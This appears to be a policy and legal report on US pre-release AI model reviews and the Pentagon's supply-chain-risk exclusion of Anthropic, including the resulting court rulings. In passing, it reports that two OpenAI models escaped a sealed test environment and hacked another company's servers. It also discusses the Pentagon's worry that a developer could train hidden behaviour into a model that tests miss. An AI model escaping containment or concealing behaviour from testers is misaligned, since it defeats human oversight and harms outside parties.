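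CAISI can also publish its findings. In late 2024 it issued joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But it cannot force a developer to submit a model, fix a fault or postpone a launch.

CAISI's position within the government is weak too, because Congress has never given it permanent legal standing. Its director Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a White House directive then curbed CAISI's work.

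The June order gives the NSA the lead, while CAISI's parent institute only has to be consulted through the Commerce Secretary. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it significant that an intelligence agency will evaluate commercial products. The NSA knows more about cyber attacks than any civilian agency, but it is less used to explaining its decisions to the public. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give oversight to a civilian-led body, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

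### How a voluntary review gains force

The best evidence of pressure is OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. OpenAI complied despite its objections, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. No official is on record threatening OpenAI with the same treatment, but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) judged that, after Anthropic's experience, companies needed to keep the government happy. OpenAI said a short delay was the best route to wider availability.

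The link between review and government contracts is still an inference. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, warns that developers who decline review may be at a disadvantage in winning contracts or becoming trusted partners. Companies seem to make the same connection. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes them pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". But no agency is publicly known to have rejected a model because its developer skipped the review. An agency could make review a condition of a particular purchase by writing it into the solicitation.

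Customers may also come to expect a review. Ropes & Gray notes that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards of care, the conduct a court expects of a reasonable company. This pressure is weaker while reviews remain secret, because a hospital, for example, cannot easily insist on a reviewed model when nobody has to disclose which models the government has reviewed or what it found.

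These pressures affect only developers that want something from the US government. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

### Late access and narrow tests

Reviewing a nearly finished model lets officials test the product customers will receive, including its safeguards. But a review in the month before release can't prevent accidents that happen earlier, while the developer is still testing the model. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Since the order lets developers ask about models "under development", officials could review a model before the company gives it wide access to tools,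 then test the final version.

A test of cyber skill can miss other dangers. A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to design a pathogen would fall below the order's threshold. Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down multiple possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. CAISI tests for such dangers, but under separate agreements. The framework's broader definition may also cover them, if reviewers interpret "national security risks" to include them.

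Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters after release, but it cannot recall weights already downloaded, so review before release matters more for open models. One defence is that the leading open models are Chinese and their developers would not submit them anyway. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. But American companies release open models too, and officials could have invited them to take part. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the administration excluded open models because it fears a few closed developers dominating the market more than it fears Chinese competition.

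### Reviewers who are also customers

The NSA sets the threshold for review and also uses frontier models in its own work. This creates a conflict of interest when computing power is scarce, because an official who recommends limiting access to a model for security reasons may also be protecting the government's own access. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. The White House objected on security grounds but also worried that Anthropic would lack the computing power to serve government users, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Anthropic denied any shortage.

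A second conflict arises when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, because an agency that learns of the flaw may want to exploit it before the manufacturer repairs it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy partly on the grounds that early access gives the government a head start in both offensive and defensive cyber operations. The June order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but the NSA advises on that too. It would help if officials who neither buy models nor conduct cyber operations advised on how widely a developer may release a model.

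Officials could also favour or punish companies for unrelated reasons. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that a government role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was suing the government when Trump signed the order, which made the concern plausible, but nobody has shown that the lawsuits affected how reviewers treated its models.

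### How much should stay secret?

The NSA needs to keep some details of its tests secret, because developers could otherwise train models to score well on them and attackers could learn which techniques worry the agency most. The White House has also kept the threshold and procedure for review secret, with less justification. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies outside the August briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

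In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models and proposes a compromise based on export control. Export control officials have long published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish a threshold for computing power or capability and keep the tests secret.

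The comparison is imperfect because an engineer knows an encryption key's length from the design, while a developer has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. With a computing threshold, companies would therefore know when to ask for a review but not what the result would be. Officials could also publish time limits and the number of completed reviews without revealing anything about the tests.

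### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies pledged to police the risks of their own systems. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and the reported terms give the government no right to test a model. The auditor's findings could still help officials if the company shared them, especially findings about models in internal use, which the framework covers only at a late stage.

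On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and made Clayton his "AI czar". Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the force's other leaders as including Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department shares responsibility for the June framework.

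The group has 120 days to assess AI's risks and recommend a role for the federal government, so its report is due around February 1, 2027. It will also examine how agencies learn of breaches and hacks and suggest better ways to respond under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The published accounts of its task do not mention testing models. Neither the Force nor the accord's signatories appear to have announced a review under these arrangements by late November.

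Clayton seems unlikely to recommend compulsory delays. Days before his appointment, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He also compared AI to aviation, saying the government had promoted both the industry and safety. But federal law requires a new airliner to pass certification before it carries passengers.

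## Excluding a supplier as a security risk: the procedure and the Anthropic case

A developer can decline a pre-release review, but an agency can exclude it without its consent. Officials can stop doing business with a supplier in several ways, and the harsher ones usually give the supplier more opportunity to defend itself. The supply chain risk designation is an exception because it can do far more damage than the end of a contract, yet one of the two statutes that authorize it gives the supplier no right to reply.

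### Ending the relationship without a security finding

The mildest option is to let a contract run out. The agency does not have to give a reason for not renewing it, and the supplier can compete for the next one. A supplier that thinks the agency ran that competition unfairly can protest to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog.

An agency that doesn't want to wait can terminate the contract for convenience. On a commercial purchase, it pays for the share of the work already done and for reasonable costs that the termination causes, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. The supplier can rarely get the decision reversed, since it would have to show bad faith or something close to it. But it isn't accused of any wrongdoing, and it stays eligible for other government work.

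Suspension and debarment bar a supplier from new contracts across the executive branch. Agencies use them mainly against firms that have committed fraud, evaded taxes or seriously failed to perform contracts. Before debarring a firm, an official must give it the reasons and 30 days to respond. If the firm disputes important facts, it normally gets a hearing, and the government must show that its version is more likely true than not. Debarment generally lasts up to three years. Suspension takes effect at once and requires less evidence, but it lapses after 12 to 18 months unless the government starts legal proceedings. Officials may not use either one as punishment.

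The law firm briefing *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, from Venable, observed that the government could have tried to debar Anthropic but did not appear to be doing so. Officials would have struggled to find grounds, because refusing a contract term is neither fraud nor poor performance. But the rules also allow debarment for any other serious matter that affects a firm's "present responsibility", and the Pentagon might have argued that it could no longer trust the company. It would have had to show Anthropic its evidence and hear the company's response before debarring it.

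### The two exclusion statutes side by side

Congress passed the forerunner of Section 3252 in 2010, when it feared that global supply chains had left military networks open to attack. It passed Section 4713 in 2018. This table compares the current texts of the two sections in the U.S. Code.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency, including the Pentagon |
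| The risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, or extract data |
| What it covers | National security systems and technology bought for inclusion in them | Nearly all information technology, including cloud services and products with embedded software |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus a statement of which purchases the exclusion covers |
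| Advice beforehand | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers, and consultation with its chief information security officer |
| Notice and reply | No requirement | Notice of the recommendation and, where security allows, its basis; 30 days to reply |
| Urgent cases | No separate procedure | The agency may act first, then must give notice and consider the reply |
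| Congress | Notice before the agency acts, including the less intrusive measures it considered | The same, except in urgent cases; also an annual report |
| Duration | No end date and no required review | Yearly review of each determination; the power itself expires at the end of 2033 |
| Reviewing court | Ordinary federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

The statutes differ most in whose conduct they cover. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" but does not define the term. A 2012 Pentagon instruction, issued under the statute's predecessor, described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic can argue that an American company with a Top Secret clearance is none of these. The Pentagon can point out that "hostile elements" need not be foreign, and that Michael called Anthropic "a hostile party" in his memorandum on the designation. This argument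 does not arise under section 4713, which covers any person. Both statutes, however, require the agency to identify a risk of something like sabotage, which is different from openly refusing to sell on the buyer's terms.

Until December 2024, Section 3252 required the Pentagon to have a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Congress then removed this safeguard from the statute, but the Pentagon's own regulations still call for the intelligence assessment, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes.

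An agency can use either statute only where its solicitation makes supply chain risk a criterion or the contract contains a clause on the subject. It can then disqualify a supplier or tell a prime contractor to leave the supplier out. Section 4713 also lets it find that a firm is not a "responsible source". Neither statute lists ending an existing contract or deleting software already in use among the permitted actions, so an agency relies on its termination rights and its control over its own computers for those steps. Anthropic's $200 million agreement may have fallen outside both statutes because it was an "other transaction", not a procurement contract.

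Section 3252 also lets the Pentagon withhold its reasons if it finds that disclosing them would be riskier than withholding them. Courts and the Government Accountability Office then cannot review action taken "under such authority". It is unclear whether this bars review of the exclusion itself or only of the decision to keep the reasons secret. The Pentagon did not test this with Anthropic, because it filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

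### Orders that reach beyond one agency

A Section 4713 determination covers only the purchases of the agency that made it. Officials can exclude a product more widely with a FASCSA order, which starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body. Under 41 U.S.C. 1323, *Functions and authorities*, the council develops standards and shares information on supply chain risk. According to Venable, it also recommends orders that exclude a supplier from agencies' purchases or require agencies to remove a product from their systems.

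Three officials, not the council, issue the orders: the homeland security secretary for civilian agencies, the defense secretary for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. An order therefore covers the whole government only if all three act. Before an order is issued, the supplier gets notice and a chance to respond. Contractors find the orders on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, which they must check at least every three months.

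The Director of National Intelligence reportedly issued the first FASCSA order in September 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. The order reportedly covered intelligence agencies and systems that hold especially sensitive intelligence, which would make it much narrower than a government-wide ban. Contractors can check its terms on SAM.gov before relying on this description. Trump's directive against Anthropic had roughly the reach of three coordinated FASCSA orders, but no council recommendation preceded it.

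### From contract demand to ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the all-lawful-uses clause as a condition. No exclusion statute applied at this stage, since either side could have declined the deal.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from December 4 to March 4, but they give different accounts of what Anthropic wanted. Michael later declared that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, his worry is understandable, because a commander in combat cannot wait to reach a supplier by phone. Anthropic maintained that it sought no role in operations beyond its usage limits, and the California court found no evidence that it had asked for one. Anthropic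 may have meant the phone call as a concession that the Pentagon found unworkable.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the clause, at 5:00 pm according to the court or 5:01 according to Venable, which cites Pentagon officials. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. His alternative was to compel supply under the DPA.

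Neither statute provides for a conditional designation. Before designating a company, the official must find a risk and conclude that no milder measure would reduce it. A threat to designate a company unless it signs implies that signing would be enough to address the risk. Hegseth never suggested at the meeting that Claude was unsafe, insecure or compromised, according to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. The government did not dispute her account.

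The best defence of the ultimatum is that negotiations can reveal whether a supplier is trustworthy. A company that insists on limiting lawful operations may be more likely to interfere with them later. But the Pentagon weakened this defence by arguing in court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing before the deadline would not have removed the risk.

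The meeting didn't serve as notice under Section 4713 either. Anthropic knew that a designation was possible, but it had three days instead of 30 and no statement of the facts against it.

### The two announcements of February 27

Trump posted his directive at 3:47 pm, more than an hour before the deadline. Amodei had publicly refused the day before, so the early posting probably made no difference. Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover.

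Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited any legal authority, as *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) pointed out three days later. A president has wide influence over what agencies buy, but Trump also declared that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. That resembles a debarment with no notice, hearing or end date.

Agencies treated the post as an order. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor), with "[p]er POTUS" given as the reason. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. In court, the government argued that the record did not show that every agency had complied immediately. That is true, and a few agencies took no relevant action, but this has little bearing on whether Trump had the power to give the order.

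Hegseth posted a little over an hour after Trump. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it, and added, "This decision is final." Both statutes require a written determination and, outside Section 4713's urgent cases, notice to Congress before an exclusion takes effect. The Pentagon had not yet written a determination or notified Congress. Its record contains no mention of any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2.

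The government says that Hegseth's post started the formal process and that the designation had legal effect only from March 3. Anthropic says he had already made the decision and left his staff to do the paperwork. His wording supports Anthropic, because he told the department to designate the company, not to consider whether it should. The timing also supports Anthropic, because he posted on Friday, February 27, and officials finished their analysis on Monday and the determination on Tuesday. Officials who already know a supplier well can make a genuine assessment quickly, but they would find it difficult to reach a different conclusion after the secretary has publicly announced a final one.

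The announcement is also hard to reconcile with Section 4713, which requires an agency to keep its notice to the supplier confidential until it has made a determination. Confidentiality protects the supplier's reputation while the supplier prepares its reply. Anthropic's customers had known about the accusation for five days by the time the company received formal notice.

### Why Hegseth's statement reached further than the statutes

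If a company makes a radio network for the Army and runs a payroll service for the Pentagon, only the radio network is a national security system, because the definition excludes routine administrative systems.

| The company's activity | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Hegseth's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds Claude into the radio network | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Uses Claude Code on a general licence to write the network's software | Allowed | Possibly barred | Barred |
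| Uses Claude to sort payroll queries from soldiers | Allowed | Barred if the contract has the clause | Barred |
| Uses Claude to answer headphone customers | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Sells headphones to Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

The last two rows have nothing to do with the security of a government system. Congress can regulate a contractor's private business, as it did in 2018 when Section 889 barred contractors from using certain Chinese telecoms equipment even outside their federal work. Venable compares Hegseth's order to Section 889 but finds no similar statute behind it. The government eventually conceded in court that no statute supported the order's ban on commercial activity, and argued that everyone should therefore have understood the order more narrowly.

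A contractor could not safely assume that in March. Mortlock and colleagues warned that the Pentagon might enforce the broad ban informally. Because it has wide freedom to choose its contractors, it could have stopped awarding contracts, without saying why, to firms that kept working with Anthropic. At a hearing that month, the Pentagon's lawyer refused to accept an injunction against this part of the order and told the judge that the department would "take action as needed".

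### The memorandum and the two letters

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum he wrote on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations if the company felt that the Pentagon had crossed its limits. He also feared that the model could "drift", or become worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his account, the risk rose in stages as Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, then asked for an approval role, and then used the press against the Pentagon. The last stage came when one of the company's leaders questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation.

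Anthropic disputes much of this. It gave the court evidence that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before it replaces the old one. The government did not rebut this evidence. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

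The Pentagon then made a narrower argument, that Anthropic could train a hidden behaviour into a model it had not yet delivered and that tests might not reveal it. This is a more serious technical concern, because nobody can inspect a large model's weights and list everything it will do, and a model that behaves well in every test could still behave differently in a rare situation. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Even so, the Pentagon could have kept the version it had tested and refused new ones while it looked for another supplier.

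On March 3 two senior officials recommended the designation, with Michael's memorandum attached, and Hegseth signed it. Anthropic received his two letters, one under each statute, the next day.

The Section 3252 letter excluded Anthropic from national security systems, effective immediately and with no end date, and gave the company 30 days to appeal to the department. Hegseth stated, as the law requires, that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Neither he nor Michael named any such measures, and Hegseth's letters to the congressional committees did not discuss them, although the statute requires it. The risk analysis came through the Pentagon's chief information officer, although the regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The Pentagon later conceded that it had made procedural errors.

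The Section 4713 letter covered a wider range of purchases and also took effect immediately, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Since Anthropic had not had 30 days to reply, only the exception for urgent cases could justify that timing. An agency that uses the exception must act within 60 days of its determination. It must also let the supplier respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, and change its decision if the response warrants it. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, 91 days after Anthropic received the letter.

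The two sides disagree about whether the case was urgent. The United States was at war with Iran, and a failure in a system used in combat could have killed people. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it. The Pentagon can answer that it immediately had to stop becoming more dependent on Claude, even though removing it would take time.

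Following the ordinary procedure would have had few drawbacks, however. If officials had sent Anthropic notice on February 27, the company would have had until March 29 to reply, and the Pentagon could have decided in early April, with five months of the changeover left. In the meantime, the Pentagon could have declined to approve new uses of Claude, which requires no security finding.

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts the designation with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude just as quickly through an ordinary exit, but prime contractors would have remained free to use it in their defence work. An official who believed Michael's warnings would not have accepted that use, while one who only wanted different contract terms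 would have had no reason to forbid it.

### What contractors had to do

The Pentagon's removal memorandum of March 5 told officials to add the ban to all current and future contracts with defence firms. Those firms had to work out what it meant for them before the courts had ruled. Trade associations told the court in California that their members had "no clear guidance" on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. A careful contractor would have taken these steps:

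1. Search its contracts for the clauses that put each designation into effect. A&O Shearman identifies them as DFARS 252.239-7018 for Section 3252 and FAR 52.204-30 for Section 4713.
2. Find Claude in its systems. Its own licences are easy to list. Claude may also be inside other companies' software, available through a cloud account or in use by a subcontractor.
3. Match each use to a contract. Under FAR 52.204-30 a use can count even if the government never receives the product, so the firm must check its working methods as well as what it delivers.
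4. Separate defence work from everything else, for example with different accounts and networks, and keep records that show the separation.
5. Report any prohibited use and submit a plan to deal with it, within the clause's deadlines of three and ten business days.
6. Certify only what it has checked. Under a companion clause, FAR 52.204-29, a firm that submits an offer represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry and disclosed any prohibited product or service it would provide or use. A knowingly false statement could bring a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

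The fourth step is the hardest for a small firm. If the same ten engineers write code for the Army and for civilian customers, using separate tools for each slows them down, and one mistake could breach the Army contract. Such a firm is the most likely to drop Claude altogether, while a firm with a large civilian business has more reason to pay to keep the work separate.

It is also somewhat unclear whether FAR 52.204-30 applied at all. A&O Shearman treats the clause as the main way Section 4713 works in practice, but Venable links it to orders that the interagency council recommends, and the clause's title refers to "Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders". A contractor could argue that one agency head's determination is not such an order. Asking the contracting officer for written instructions would be safer and could also help the contractor claim the cost of replacing Claude.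 A firm on a commercial contract can usually negotiate over price before accepting a new clause.

### Signs of a defective exclusion

An outsider without access to secret intelligence can still check when the government gave its reasons and whether they changed. If officials wrote the reasons after the decision, they may have done so to justify it. Michael's memorandum came three days after Hegseth called his decision final, and Michael added to his explanation in declarations on March 17 and 24. The government also cited an internal message in which Amodei accused the Pentagon of lying, but the press published it on March 4, after the determination. An agency may explain its original reasons more fully later, but a change in the main reason is a worse sign. Here, the government first warned about interference with deployed models, then replaced that warning with one about future versions.

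Skipping notice matters most when the supplier could have corrected a mistake. Anthropic could have explained in a short letter that it had no access to deployed models. The argument for acting without notice depends on whether the supplier could misuse the warning. A supplier that had planted malicious code, for example, could use the 30 days to hide the evidence. The Pentagon offered no evidence that Anthropic would have misused the notice.

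Another test is whether the ban's scope matches the risk. Michael wrote about military operations, but the bans of February 27 also led the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission to drop Claude. An agency can defend a broad exclusion if the same flaw threatens all its systems, as malicious code in a widely used program would. But the concern that a supplier will object to a military operation does not apply to an agency that regulates mortgages.

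Continued dealings with the supplier are harder to interpret. An agency can fear a product and still use it during a planned changeover, because removing it suddenly can also be dangerous. New agreements cast more doubt on the stated fear. When Michael wrote on March 4 that a contract was "very close", he was offering to keep buying from a company that Hegseth had just declared a risk. The Pentagon could say that the right terms would have restored its trust, but this again conflicts with its claim that Anthropic might alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. The government's later use of Mythos raises the same problem.

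Another question is whether the danger is specific to the excluded supplier. In California the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model that nobody can fully inspect, and relied instead on its distrust of the company. A buyer can reasonably treat two identical products differently if it has good reason to distrust one of the sellers. The Pentagon's reasons for distrust included one executive's question about an operation and Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits that the department had accepted for two years. The other main reason was the company's public criticism of the Pentagon. This is weak evidence of sabotage, because a company planning to interfere secretly with a model would have little reason to make its objections public.

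## Challenging an exclusion in court

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. It won in California but lost in Washington, and the loss is enough to keep it out of Pentagon work. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that a supplier designated under both statutes has to defeat both designations.

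### Two statutes, two courts

Congress required suppliers to challenge Section 4713 exclusions directly in the D.C. Circuit. It set no such requirement for Section 3252, so a supplier excluded under that statute sues in federal district court, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on judicial review of federal agencies. Anthropic filed a case in each court on March 9, 2026. The district court case, in California, also covered Trump's and Hegseth's posts of February 27, which the D.C. Circuit case did not cover because they were not Section 4713 determinations.

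Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the posts and the Section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. The Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for her order to be suspended on an emergency basis. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

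Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for similar protection. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied the request on April 8. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But they agreed to speed up the case, and heard argument on May 19. The decision took four more months, partly because the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June. Anthropic filed a second petition challenging the reaffirmation, and the court combined the two petitions and ordered more briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary.

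On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation, with Katsas and Rao in the majority and Henderson dissenting. Anthropic petitioned for rehearing en banc on October 13, and the government opposed it on November 18. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote about it on November 20. An order could come at any time, so the docket for case 26-1049 is worth checking before relying on the ruling.

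### Does an open restriction "manipulate" a product?

The two statutes define supply chain risk in similar sentences, but Congress chose different words for the later one.

| | Section 3252 (first enacted in 2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
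| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product |

Katsas held that Anthropic's training of Claude fits the 2018 wording. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Training shapes how the model works, and a refusal denies the user a function. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk, because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude this way.

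Anthropic argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the whole definition to people with bad motives. Katsas disagreed because, as National Law Review summarises his reasoning, "manipulate" appears in both lists of verbs and does not always imply bad intent. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on what a supplier does to its product's function, not on why. There is also a practical argument for this reading, since soldiers who depend on a system that refuses a lawful order in combat are in the same danger whatever its maker intended.

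Henderson concluded that Anthropic falls outside the definition. At the May hearing, she had seen no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government. The statute's text gives her conclusion good support. Congress required malice for introducing an "unwanted function". That requirement would have almost no effect if every deliberate design choice counted as manipulation, because officials could call an innocent unwanted function manipulation and avoid having to show malice. The word "otherwise" also suggests that manipulation should resemble the acts listed before it, and selling a product with a disclosed limit does not much resemble sabotage.

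The text also supports the majority's reading. The same list includes "extract data", which does not require malice. Congress also had the 2010 definition available as a model and replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". A court that required hostile intent would partly undo those changes.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats. Hearings, committee reports and floor statements can show what problem legislators meant to address. For the older statute, Lin used a 2010 Senate report that described counterfeit parts and malicious code. The 2018 act followed alarm about foreign suppliers such as Kaspersky and Huawei. But legislators often respond to one problem with words that cover others, and Frazier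 accepts that legislative history does not settle a case. Such history helps Anthropic most if judges first find "manipulate" ambiguous.

Lin interpreted only Section 3252. She held that it covers "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking difficult questions or refusing a term. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions because Section 3252, the older statute, requires an adversary. The two rulings are therefore compatible on the definitions.

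The majority's definition covers far more companies than Anthropic. All the major developers train their models to refuse some requests, so they all "manipulate" their models in Katsas's sense. To exclude a company, however, an agency must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These requirements protect developers only to the extent that courts are willing to check the agency's findings.

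### Was there enough evidence?

The majority found "ample support" for the designation. It cited Anthropic's statement that the company encodes restrictions into Claude, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might use the model's design to block functions the department needed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court also relied on Anthropic's ability to train and update the model and on Claude's past refusals of government requests. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after deployment.

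That retreat did not decide the case, because Katsas saw a separate problem. He suggested at the hearing that, even setting aside the rhetoric and the "kill switch", the Pentagon would still be concerned that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

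Lin examined much of the same history and found it weak evidence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before installing it. It had also audited its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim to have found any. A contractor's report on the company, dated February 26, identified none of the risks that the Pentagon later cited.

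Most of the dispute about this evidence depends on what "manipulate" means. If the government has to prove that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a model, it has little evidence. But if it only has to show that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the company's own description is enough.

The majority's argument from Anthropic's trained refusals is weak even on the majority's own reading. The two limits that caused the dispute were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, so the trained refusals it acknowledged were not necessarily refusals to help with surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can answer that a company able to train in one refusal can train in another, but that supports a concern about the next model more than an urgent need to exclude the current one.

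### Notice and less intrusive measures

Hegseth used Section 4713's exception for urgent cases to skip the usual 30 days for a reply, and the majority upheld his decision to immediately exclude Anthropic. If the exception applied, postponing notice was not an error, so the court did not need to excuse it.

If the exception did not apply, the government could still argue that the mistake was harmless. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation after it took effect and reached the same result in June, which suggests that an earlier reply would have changed nothing. But by June, officials had spent three months defending the designation in court and had publicly committed to it. They might have been more open to Anthropic's explanation in March, when they still believed the company could alter deployed models.

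The government made a similar argument to Lin about the Pentagon's procedural errors under Section 3252, saying that Hegseth was firmly committed to his course. Courts excuse an agency's mistake only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the decision, and Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more. She also noted that Emil Michael, the official who assessed the risk, was negotiating the disputed contract at the same time. Michael said a 2025 reorganisation had given his office the job of assessing risk, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation that assigns it to the intelligence under secretary.

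The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Lin called his statements on this "boilerplate" because the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The Pentagon told her that ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred firms.

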